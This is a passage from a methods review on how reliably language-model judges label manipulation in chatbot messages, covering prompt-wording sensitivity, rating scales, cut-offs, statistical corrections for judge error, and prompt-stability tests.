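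Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the effect of a score's position in a list from the effect of its meaning. Six open models scored stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5 using a list that described each score. The researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often (28% against 17%). GPT-OSS-120B picked all five at nearly equal rates. Telling the judges to ignore the order barely reduced the bias, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

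Shortening the list of options does not reliably reduce order effects. In the sentiment study, cutting the scale from five points to two made the labels of one small model, Qwen3-8B, much more stable when the order was reversed. But Xu and colleagues found that position bias in most of their judges was lowest with three or five options and higher with two or nine. With two options, Gemma-3-27B chose one of the two positions about 59% of the time, judging from the reported figures.

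The order of criteria also affects scores. When Xu and colleagues had the judges score four or six qualities in one prompt, moving a quality within the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 on the five-point scale. A prompt that checks for eight manipulative cues at once also lists several criteria, so how often a judge reports "false urgency" might depend partly on whether that cue comes first or last.

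An overall result can stay nearly the same when the order of the answer options is reversed. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, repeated its analysis with the options reversed. Its main measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584, though individual changes may have cancelled out.

### Yes or no, 1 to 5, or 0 to 100

When the judge answers a yes-or-no question, it decides how much manipulation is enough for a message to count as manipulative, whereas when it gives a numerical score, the researcher chooses that cut-off afterwards.

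Early evidence favoured plain labels over probabilities. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, a preprint later published as *What's in a Prompt?*, compared asking for a label with asking for a probability for each label. On 3,480 social-media comments, ChatGPT's accuracy in detecting toxicity was 74% with labels and 69% with probabilities, and PaLM 2's was 85% and 79%. Falcon-7b was more accurate with probabilities but was wrong most of the time either way. These models date from 2023, and part of their difficulty with probabilities was arithmetic, such as giving values that did not add up to 1.

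Current models handle scores much better, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had ten recent reasoning models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the judges' average scores were typically within 0.16 points of the human average. Changing only the scale still moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points.

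Most of that movement came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges rated toxicity too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models read zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. Among the other scales, the average difference was only 0.07 points. Describing each score in the prompt also reduced the problem. A manipulation scale centred on zero would risk the same confusion, because it is unclear what a negative amount of manipulation means.

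The choice among ordinary scales seems to matter more for some kinds of rating than for others. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate text on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They converted the scores to a common range and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only when the scores match exactly, not just in rank order. A model's toxicity scores agreed closely across the three scales (0.95 on average), but its scores for the quality of chatbot answers agreed less well (0.74). Ratings of blatant manipulation may be similarly consistent across scales, like the toxicity scores, while ratings of subtle manipulation may vary more, like the answer-quality scores.

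The models agreed most with 12 human raters on the 0–5 scale, at 0.85, compared with 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. These differences are small and come from 150 items. For chatbot answers, the 0–10 scale did best. The overall result is a reason to consider a 0–5 scale, but not to assume it will be best for manipulation.

A finer scale may also separate fewer levels than it offers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models tend to heap their scores on a few values. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes this as a property of asking a language model for a number directly. If a judge scores 150 of 1,000 messages at exactly 70 out of 100, the flag rate will be 15 percentage points higher under a rule of "70 or more" than under "more than 70".

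### Where the cut-off falls

The same problem is easier to see on a five-point scale. In this invented example, a judge scores 1,000 messages from 1 (not manipulative) to 5 (extremely manipulative).

| Score | Messages | Flagged if the cut-off is 3 | Flagged if the cut-off is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 230 | 230 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
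| Flag rate | | 35% | 12% |

The scores are identical, but one team would report that about a third of the messages are manipulative and the other about an eighth, because only the first counts the 230 messages that scored 3. Moving the cut-off changes the definition of manipulation, as adding "strongly" to "pressures" in the prompt would. If the scale describes 3 as "somewhat manipulative", a cut-off of 3 is easy to defend, but if it describes 3 as "unclear", the same cut-off counts doubtful messages as manipulative.

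The effect of a layout change also depends on the cut-off. Suppose a new layout raises the score of three in ten messages by one point, except those already at 5. The average score rises by only about 0.3. With a cut-off of 3, 81 messages move up from a score of 2, raising the flag rate from 35% to 43%. With a cut-off of 4, 69 messages move up from a score of 3, raising the flag rate from 12% to 19%, a relative increase of more than 50%.

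A change in rating is less likely to change the decision when few items score near the cut-off. In the third task that Xie and Alanwar tested, models predicted the star ratings of reviews. Putting the reviews in new batches changed the rating for 16% to 21% of them, but only 3% to 4% switched between a positive and a negative decision.

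## How shifted labels change reported rates and findings

A study that uses a manipulation judge can report three kinds of result. The first is a flag rate, such as the 8.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses that contained a cue when the prompt did not ask for any. The second is a difference between conditions, such as the 21.5-percentage-point rise to 30.3% when the prompt did ask for cues. The third is a link between the labels and another variable, such as whether people who read appeals to guilt changed their minds. A shift in the judge's decision threshold affects each differently, so a judge may be accurate enough for one kind of result but not for another.

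### When judge error cancels in a comparison

Let T be the true share of manipulative messages, R the judge's recall and F its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share R of the manipulative messages and a share F of the rest:

flag rate = R × T + F × (1 − T) = F + (R − F) × T

If R and F are the same in two conditions, the lone F disappears when one flag rate is subtracted from the other:

difference in flag rates = (R − F) × (T₁ − T₂)

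If a judge's error rates are the same for two groups, the measured difference between the groups keeps its direction but shrinks. Suppose the true rates of manipulation are 10% and 30%, and the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 5%. It then flags 13.5% and 30.5%, a gap of 17 points instead of 20. If a looser wording raises recall to 0.95 and the false-positive rate to 10%, the judge flags 18.5% and 35.5%. Both rates rise by five points, but the gap stays at 17 points.

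The choice of wording can still distort ratios. One condition actually contains three times as much manipulation as the other, but the measured ratio is 2.3 with the stricter wording and 1.9 with the looser one.

### When one condition has more borderline messages

The errors don't cancel if the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other. In an invented example, 10% of the messages from each of two chatbots are manipulative. The judge catches 90% of these and also flags 1% of the plainly harmless messages. Chatbot A writes mostly dry prose, so only 5% of its harmless messages are borderline, compared with 30% for Chatbot B, which makes honest but emotional appeals.

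| Judge's wording | Flag rate, chatbot A | Flag rate, chatbot B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 20% of borderline harmless messages | 10.8% | 15.0% | 4.3 points |
| Flags 50% of borderline harmless messages | 12.1% | 23.1% | 11.0 points |

The two chatbots have the same true rate of manipulation, but rewording the prompt more than doubles the reported gap between them, because the new wording mainly changes the labels on borderline messages and chatbot B writes more of those.

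Errors like these can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two judges labeled answers for correctness rather than manipulation. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower based on one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower based on the other's. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

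The judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers when Gemma had written them. Youden's J (R − F), which is 0 when a judge flags both kinds of answer equally often, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

In mathematics, the judges' J values did not differ clearly between the two models. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the judges' raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. Small differences between two chatbots' flag rates may be similarly misleading.

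### Google DeepMind's judge on clear and hard cases

Akbulut and colleagues give more information about their judge's accuracy than a flag rate alone would, but not enough to work out its errors in the experiment. Their validation data contained 499 responses from 271 conversations, some of them synthetic. Crowdworkers made 5,401 annotations of individual cues, and experts and the research team added more.

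The judge's accuracy was 0.948 on the clear examples and 0.573 on the harder challenge set. For each cue, two to five university professors had labelled the clear examples, and the challenge set contained up to 100 responses.

Ordinary responses are probably between these two sets in difficulty, because the clear examples leave out the messages a judge is most likely to get wrong and the challenge set contains little else. An earlier version of the judge selected the challenge set, so testing on it also can't reveal manipulation that both versions missed.

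The human labels are uncertain too. On a small sample of the hard cases, the experts' agreement with both the judge and lay readers was close to chance, so the judge's error rate on such messages depends on whose labels count as correct.

The paper does not test a different wording, definition, set of examples or judge model on the same responses. It also does not report separate error rates for the two steering conditions, or the judge's accuracy on the combined verdict that a response contains at least one cue. The researchers report flag rates only for conversations about public policy because they validated the judge only on that topic.

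### Eight chances for a false positive

The combined verdict needs its own validation because each of the eight checks can produce a false positive. If each check wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − f)⁸

| False-positive rate for each cue | Harmless responses flagged for at least one cue |
|---|---|
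| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 2.0% | 14.9% |
| 4.6% | 31% |

The errors probably overlap, since a response that looks like an appeal to fear may also look like false urgency. If all eight checks erred on the same responses, the combined error rate would be no higher than the rate for one check.

The last row uses the false-positive rate implied by the judge's accuracy, precision and recall on the clear examples. If errors are independent, that rate cannot apply to each cue in ordinary responses, because it would produce more flags than the judge gave in either condition. But even a much lower rate, about 1.1% per cue, could produce the entire 8.8% through independent errors on harmless responses.

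In synthetic conversations where Akbulut and colleagues told the model to help a simulated participant reach a decision without steering them to one side, the judge flagged 1.9% of the model's responses. Even if every flag was wrong, the combined false-positive rate in these conversations was only about 1.9%. The rate could be higher when the model argues for one side, since honest but forceful arguments are easier to mistake for manipulation.

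Eight checks also raise recall for responses that contain several cues. If the judge has a 70% chance of detecting each of two cues, and the detections are independent, it flags the response 91% of the time. A prompt that asks for manipulative cues probably produces more responses with several cues, so recall may be higher with explicit steering than without it, which would widen the gap between the two flag rates.

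### Correcting the flag rate

Rearranging the flag-rate equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic way to estimate prevalence from an imperfect measurement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

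The next table applies it to the DeepMind rates. The recall of 0.9 and the three false-positive rates are illustrative assumptions about the combined verdict, and they are the same for both conditions.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True rate without explicit steering (8.8% flagged) | True rate with explicit steering (30.3% flagged) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 24.2 points | 3.8 |
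| 3% | 6.7% | 31.4% | 24.7 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 29.8% | 25.3 points | 6.7 |

The lower rate nearly halves between the first row and the last, while the higher one changes by only about a tenth. Harmless responses are more common without explicit steering, so false positives make up a larger share of the flags there. At a false-positive rate of 3%, they account for about a third of the flags without explicit steering and 7% with it.

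False positives and missed cases balance when the true rate equals F / (F + 1 − R), where F is the false-positive rate and R is recall. The flag rate overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above, so even a low flag rate can be accurate or too low. With a recall of 0.9, the balance point is 9% for a false-positive rate of 1% and 33% for a rate of 5%. This is why 8.8% in the first row and 30.3% in the last hardly change.

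DeepMind's finding that explicit steering increases manipulative cues is much more reliable than the 8.8% figure. If the true rate were 6.7% in both conditions, the judge would have to flag about 26% of harmless responses under explicit steering, compared with 3% without it, to produce the 30.3% flag rate. That is hard to believe, especially since the explicit prompt told the model to use these cues.

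### Problems with the correction

The correction can produce a negative rate. With a false-positive rate of 3%, the 1.9% flag rate in the synthetic control conversations becomes −1.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Its judge classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar, and it wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar. In a manipulation study, a clearly negative result would suggest that the assumed false-positive rate is too high for that set of messages.

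The margin of error on a corrected rate also depends on how precisely a team knows its judge's error rates. Suppose the judge labels 6,000 responses and flags 8.8%. On a separate set of responses that human readers labeled, 200 as harmless and 100 as manipulative, the judge has a false-positive rate of 3% and a recall of 0.9. Under the basic variance formula in Lee and colleagues, which treats responses as independent, the rate corrected for the judge's errors is 6.7% plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be 0.8 points.

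Nearly 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on only 200 harmless responses. Having people label 1,000 harmless responses would cut the margin of error to about 1.5 points, while having the judge label more responses would barely help. When manipulation is rare, most of the human effort should go into checking harmless responses.

Lee and colleagues assume that human readers agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. That is a strong assumption for the hard cases in the DeepMind study, where experts and lay readers agreed no better than chance. A team could still correct its flag rate to match either the experts' labels or the lay readers', but the two corrected rates might differ.

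The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the human-labelled sample as in the messages being corrected. Lee and colleagues show that, if this holds, the proportion of positive cases may differ between the two. But error rates measured on one chatbot may not apply to another. In Fiedler's biology test, using one set of error rates for both models moved the estimated difference further from the correct value, from −12.7 to −33.0 points with one judge and from −11.5 to −21.8 points with the other.

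Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident error but left one interval ranging from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by J, so a J close to zero magnifies any uncertainty.

Fiedler also tested PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels in a small sample and adjusts them using the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all messages − judge's rate in the sample)

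In PPI++, the weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology, its estimate of the difference had the right direction but was 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ was still the most dependable of the methods Fiedler compared, though it needs separate human labels for each model.

### Links between labels and persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also examined whether cues were associated with changes in belief or behaviour. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if their conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so if they contained attacks on an out-group or attempts to cast doubt on other sources.

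These results are exploratory, because the researchers tested cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If all eight cues had been common enough to include, chance alone would have produced an average of 1.6 significant results at the 5% level across the 32 tests.

Random judge errors usually weaken the correlation between manipulation and an outcome such as persuasion. If 6.7% of messages are manipulative, and the judge flags 90% of those and 3% of the rest, a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as about 0.08. This calculation assumes the errors are unrelated to the outcome. If emotional but honest messages persuade more people and also attract more false flags, the labels will appear to predict persuasion even if manipulation has no effect.

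Conversation length could create a false link in the other direction. The correlations use whether a cue occurred anywhere in a conversation, so each extra response gives the judge another chance to flag one. If the judge wrongly detects an appeal to guilt in 0.4% of responses, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 2% of five-response conversations and 6% of fifteen-response ones. If people who are hard to persuade talk for longer, appeals to guilt will seem less effective than they are. Longer conversations are also more likely to contain genuine cues, and a simple correlation does not adjust for length.

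Participants were randomly assigned to steering conditions, so their outcomes can be compared without relying on the judge's labels. On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the flag rate, but participants' beliefs and behaviour did not differ significantly between the two steering conditions. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make a model more persuasive.

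### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a false result, by accident or on purpose, through the choice of model, prompt or settings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. The labels included hate speech, misinformation, political ideology and humour, but not manipulation.

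Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to produce one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

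| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Even the best models had a risk of about 31%.

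Random labels rarely created a false difference between groups, but GPT-4o's labels did in about a quarter of the cases where the human labels showed none. Errors equally common in both groups would weaken real differences rather than create false ones. This suggests that the models made different errors in different groups of texts, as the judge does with chatbots A and B.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false difference, although the two estimates may be almost identical. In a follow-up test, the human-based and model-based estimates differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. The 31% figure is also probably too high for the best current judges, because the tested models are dated (GPT-4o was the strongest) and risk generally fell as models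 became more capable.

Researchers who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. These figures are high partly because there were so many combinations, roughly 90 or more for most hypotheses. They also reflect changes in both the model and the prompt, so they do not show the effect of rewording alone.

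### Why prompt choice seemed to matter so little

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to find what predicted a wrong conclusion. Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. This is compatible with the evidence that wording can change a large share of labels, because the regression measured something much narrower.

The analysis included only whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief. It had no term for individual paraphrases, definitions or questions. If one paraphrase helps on hate speech and hurts on ideology, neither effect would show up in the averages for those two features.

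The regression also controlled for label accuracy, measured by F1 score. But changing accuracy is one of the main ways a prompt can affect a conclusion. The best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 F1 points on average, and the regression attributes the effects of that gap to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

Explained variance is a poor guide to practical importance here. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance. More than half of this explained variance came from whether the analysis had found a significant difference, about a fifth from the task, and just 2.5% from the choice of model, even though the risk ranged from 31% to 50% between models.

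The regression predicts errors in comparisons between groups. If a new wording raises the flag rate by five points in both groups, the difference between them stays the same. Prompt choice could therefore have a large effect on a published flag rate and a much smaller one on the difference between groups.

Adding examples or a longer description is not enough to prevent wrong conclusions. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were a bigger risk. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the models' labels falsely showed a significant difference in up to about 70% of cases.

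### What human labels can repair

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels to reduce these errors. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones helped little, and false differences still occurred in 30% to 38% of cases. Using only the human labels worked much better, and with 100 of them, false differences fell to about 10%.

Two statistical corrections also helped. Design-based supervised learning uses a random sample of human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors. In confidence-driven inference, people label more of the texts on which the model is likely to be wrong. The method then adjusts for that selection and estimates how much weight to give the model's labels. With 100 human labels, it reduced the rate of false differences to about 5%, the level a standard significance test allows.

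Both methods made real differences harder to detect. The rate of missed or reversed differences was up to 60 points higher than when the researchers simply mixed human and model labels. Removing the model's bias makes the estimate depend more on a small human sample, which widens the estimate's margin of error.

With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models. This strongly supports collecting human labels, but it may not apply fully to manipulation. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. A manipulation study that did the same would lose many of its borderline messages, where rewording the prompt or definition has the most influence.

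A study needs more human labels to detect a smaller difference in rates. If human readers found rates similar to DeepMind's 8.8% and 30.3%, labelling 50 responses from each condition would be enough to detect the difference about 80% of the time. To have the same chance of distinguishing a chatbot with a true rate of 6% from one with 9%, a team would need about 1,200 labelled responses from each. These estimates assume accurate labels and unrelated responses, so a study that takes several responses from each conversation would need more labels.

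## Measuring whether labels survive a change of prompt

A team can test how much its judge's labels depend on the prompt's wording before it collects any human labels. The team runs several versions of the prompt on the same sample of messages and measures how well the labels agree, although labels that stay the same across prompts can still be wrong. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a manipulation label, so the evidence here comes from judges of political texts, question types, factual claims and customer feedback.

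### Seven steps

1. Fix the texts. Draw a random sample of the messages that the study will analyse, and give the judge exactly the same texts under every prompt. A few hundred may be too few. With 250 statements per judge, ten of the 24 factuality results that *JudgeSense* analyses were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.
2. Repeat one prompt. Run the original several times with the settings that the study will use, to measure the judge's reliability.
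3. Write or generate paraphrases. Vary the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary, and keep the answer format, label order and examples the same.
4. Check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. Do this before looking at any labels, so that the results cannot influence which paraphrases stay in the test.
5. Label every message under every prompt. Keep the raw answers, and count refusals and unreadable replies separately.
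6. Compute agreement between the repeated runs and between the paraphrases, and record the flag rate under each prompt.
7. Inspect the messages that flip. If they expose a gap in the definition, revise the prompt and repeat the test on new messages.

The temperature used in the second step matters. Subasic and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between repeated runs at a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 0.7, Fleiss' kappa fell to 0.39, about the same as their average across five wordings. A team that measured reliability at one temperature and tested paraphrases at another could badly misjudge the effect of wording.

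How much the labels change also depends on the kind of paraphrase. In one test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms moved a model's annotations by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so a test limited to synonyms would have made this prompt look robust. But turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and the version with restructured clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

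*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports such a test. A model had labelled work tasks by their exposure to automation, and GPT-5.4 then wrote three new versions of the prompt. These kept the numerical thresholds and consistency rules but changed the wording, sentence structure and section order. On 1,000 tasks, the new versions gave the same yes-or-no label as the original in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases. On the finer scale of exposure levels, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level, but a single step flips the yes-or-no label if it crosses the cut-off. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each level, so the share of flips in the full collection could differ.

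### Repeated runs and paraphrases as raters

The Prompt Stability Score, which Barrie and colleagues first released in 2024 and revised in May 2026, automates much of this procedure in a Python package. It borrows its logic from human coding, where researchers check whether one coder labels a text the same way twice and whether different coders agree. In the package, each repeated run or each paraphrase takes the place of a coder. The score is Krippendorff's alpha:

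alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ after shuffling all the labels among the texts. Alpha across repeated runs measures reliability, while alpha across paraphrases measures prompt sensitivity. A low alpha across paraphrases means high sensitivity.

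A separate model, PEGASUS, writes the paraphrases, and its temperature controls how far they stray from the original. At low temperatures they resemble wordings another researcher might choose, while at high temperatures they may change the meaning or turn into nonsense. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat low temperatures as the main test and high ones as a stress test. They generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, and ran each original prompt 30 times. The main runs used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

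They tested two outcomes on each of six datasets. The last column shows the outcomes they list as fragile, meaning alpha soon fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely at fairly low paraphraser temperatures.

| Texts | First outcome | Second outcome | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators' tweets | Author's party | Populist language | Neither |
| UK party manifestos | Left or right | Scale from 1 to 10 | Neither |
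| *New York Times* articles | Tone, all articles | Tone, short articles only | Both |
| Tweets about Donald Trump | For or against | For, against or neither | Both |
| Survey answers on the most important issue | Six categories | Twelve categories | Both |
| Profiles of US voters | Vote, from eight characteristics | Vote, from six characteristics | Second |

Populist language is probably the outcome most like manipulation, because it is a contested concept that a writer can express indirectly. It is not among the seven fragile outcomes, although its score took longer than most to settle over repeated runs. The result is mildly encouraging for manipulation judges, but it comes from one concept and one old model.

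Some of the fragility may come from the original prompts. The news prompt told the model to label each article "positive or negative", then offered "neutral" as a third answer. Paraphrases could easily resolve that contradiction differently. Newer models may also give more stable labels. Barrie and colleagues repeated four of the weakest tests with GPT-4o mini, and its labels were more stable on all but the voter profiles with six characteristics. Those profiles omitted the voter's party and ideology, so the model had little evidence to base a label on.

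The exercise produced about 3.1 million labels and cost roughly $158, of which about $100 went to the news articles because they were long. A random 2% of the data, costing about $3, reproduced the basic pattern for most datasets. A manipulation study could run a useful test with 7,500 labels, by running ten paraphrases once each and the original prompt five times on 500 messages. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more per label.

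The package's confidence intervals for alpha may be skewed upward. The main text describes resampling whole texts for the paraphrase test, but according to the appendix, the code resamples individual labels. If it draws the same label twice, the two copies agree, which raises alpha. If the true alpha were 0.70, the resampled values would average about 0.73 with the original prompt and ten paraphrases, and about 0.85 with only two prompts. Resampling whole texts, as *JudgeSense* does, avoids the problem.

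### Agreement between pairs of prompts

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a simpler measure called inter-prompt reliability. Despite the name, it measures prompt sensitivity, because the wording changes. For any two prompts i and j:

agreement (i, j) = texts that i and j label the same / all texts

Liu calculates this for every pair of prompts and reports the average and the standard deviation. With 20 prompts, there are 190 pairs. A low average means labels often depend on the wording. A high standard deviation means some pairs of prompts agree much better than others, perhaps because one or two prompts produce different results from the rest.

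Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts for each of two tasks and tested them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer each one called for, such as a person or a location. In the second, they graded 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-level scale of truthfulness.

On the first task, GPT-4o mini's agreement averaged about 71%, with a standard deviation of more than 10 points. Its accuracy ranged from 54.6% with the prompt containing "what kind of answer are they expecting" to 80.8% with the prompt containing "identify the type of answer the question is expecting". Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. (The paper's introduction gives a different overall range, 61% to 90%.) A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported any of these accuracies.

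On the PolitiFact task, agreement varied by only about 3 points from pair to pair. Liu concludes that wording matters much less when a model can rely on factual knowledge than when it has to interpret a text. By that reasoning, a manipulation judge would be among the judges more sensitive to wording.

However, much of the contrast comes from the scoring. Liu gave partial credit for similar PolitiFact grades, scoring each pair of grades as 1 minus the distance between them as a fraction of the largest possible distance. If the six grades are evenly spaced, two prompts that differ by one grade on every statement still score 80%. When Liu counted only identical grades, agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 46% to 71%, so even the best pairs only matched GPT-4o mini's average on the first task. The PolitiFact labels were therefore not more stable, although agreement varied less from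 one pair of prompts to another.

### Two cases of 100 messages

Liu's measure also does not correct for chance, which matters when few messages are manipulative. In these two invented cases, a judge labels 100 messages under prompts A and B.

| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 20 | 3 |
| Flagged by B | 30 | 5 |
| Flagged by both | 18 | 2 |
| Flagged by neither | 68 | 94 |
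| Raw agreement | 86% | 96% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Change in flag rate from A to B | +10 points | +2 points |

In the first case, the two prompts produce 200 labels, of which 50 are "yes" and 150 are "no". The chance that two labels drawn from this pool differ is:

2 × 50 × 150 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.377

The prompts disagree on 14 of the 100 messages, so alpha is 1 − 0.14 / 0.377, or about 0.63. The second case has only eight "yes" labels, so the expected disagreement is about 0.077. The prompts disagree on four messages, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.077, or about 0.48.

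Raw agreement is higher for the rare label because both prompts leave the same 94 messages unflagged. But only two of the six messages flagged by at least one prompt are flagged by both.

Subasic and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of measure in real data. Judgments were identical 32% of the time on yes-or-no tasks and 14% of the time on tasks with wider scales, yet Fleiss' kappa was lower on the yes-or-no tasks, at 0.21 against 0.28. The kappa values in their detailed results are higher, but the average is still lower for yes-or-no tasks, at 0.34 against 0.46.

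When a label is rare, a single message can change alpha noticeably. If one of the three messages flagged only under prompt B were no longer flagged, alpha would rise from 0.48 to 0.56 in the second case, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 in the first. Raw agreement would rise by one point in both. A larger sample makes alpha more stable. Reporting raw agreement and alpha together shows readers how many labels changed and how few flags alpha is based on.

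Neither figure shows whether the label changes cancel out. Suppose each prompt flags 20 of the 100 messages, with only 13 in common. Fourteen labels change, so raw agreement is 86%, as in the first case, and alpha is lower, at 0.56. Yet the flag rate is 20% under both prompts. The first case is worse for a study that reports only a flag rate, because the rate rises by half. Changes that cancel out are at least as harmful if a study links individual labels to whether people changed their minds.

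*The signal is the ceiling* cites an experiment by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2025) in which 100 very different wordings, from 32 terse words to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, had little effect on correlation-based measures. Like AUROC, a correlation stays the same when a new wording raises every score equally, so this result does not show that a flag rate would be stable.

A finding can also be more or less stable than the labels behind it. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the scores that a judge gave them under five wordings of its prompt. When the judge compared answers with a reference text, models changed rank in 43% of comparisons between wordings. In one set of open-ended dialogue ratings, the ranking never changed. But across all the datasets tested, the judges' labels were more consistent for comparisons with a reference text (a kappa of 0.47) than for open-ended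 dialogue ratings (0.28). A few changed labels can reorder models of similar quality, but a ranking can survive many if the models are far apart. A team comparing two chatbots should therefore repeat the comparison under every paraphrase of the judge's prompt.

### Reading the messages that flip

Texts whose labels change with the prompt are often hard for people to label too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made 64 versions of a prompt by switching six parts on and off, including the definition and the classification rules. Seven open models used these versions on yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, and three human coders labelled the same texts.

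For each text, the researchers measured how evenly the 64 labels were split, from 0 if they were all the same to 0.5 for an even split. In the studies where human agreement was relatively high, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.041 on texts that all three people labelled the same way and 0.165 on texts they disagreed about. For a single text, a score near 0.041 means that one or two of the 64 prompt versions produced a different label from the rest, and a score near 0.165 means that about six did. Of the seven models, all but Mistral 7B showed this pattern.

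Rerunning the same prompt was a less dependable way to find the texts that divided people. At a temperature of 1, only three of the seven models changed their labels significantly more often on those texts. Changing the prompt may therefore reveal doubtful texts that repeated runs miss. However, the prompt changes went beyond paraphrasing. Adding or removing a definition can change which texts ought to count, so some of the changed labels may have been correct.

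Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement, both among people and between people and models. This is the main reason to read the messages whose labels changed instead of only counting them. If those messages have something in common, such as a real deadline, the definition is probably unclear about that case. If nearly all the changes come from one paraphrase, it has probably changed the task.

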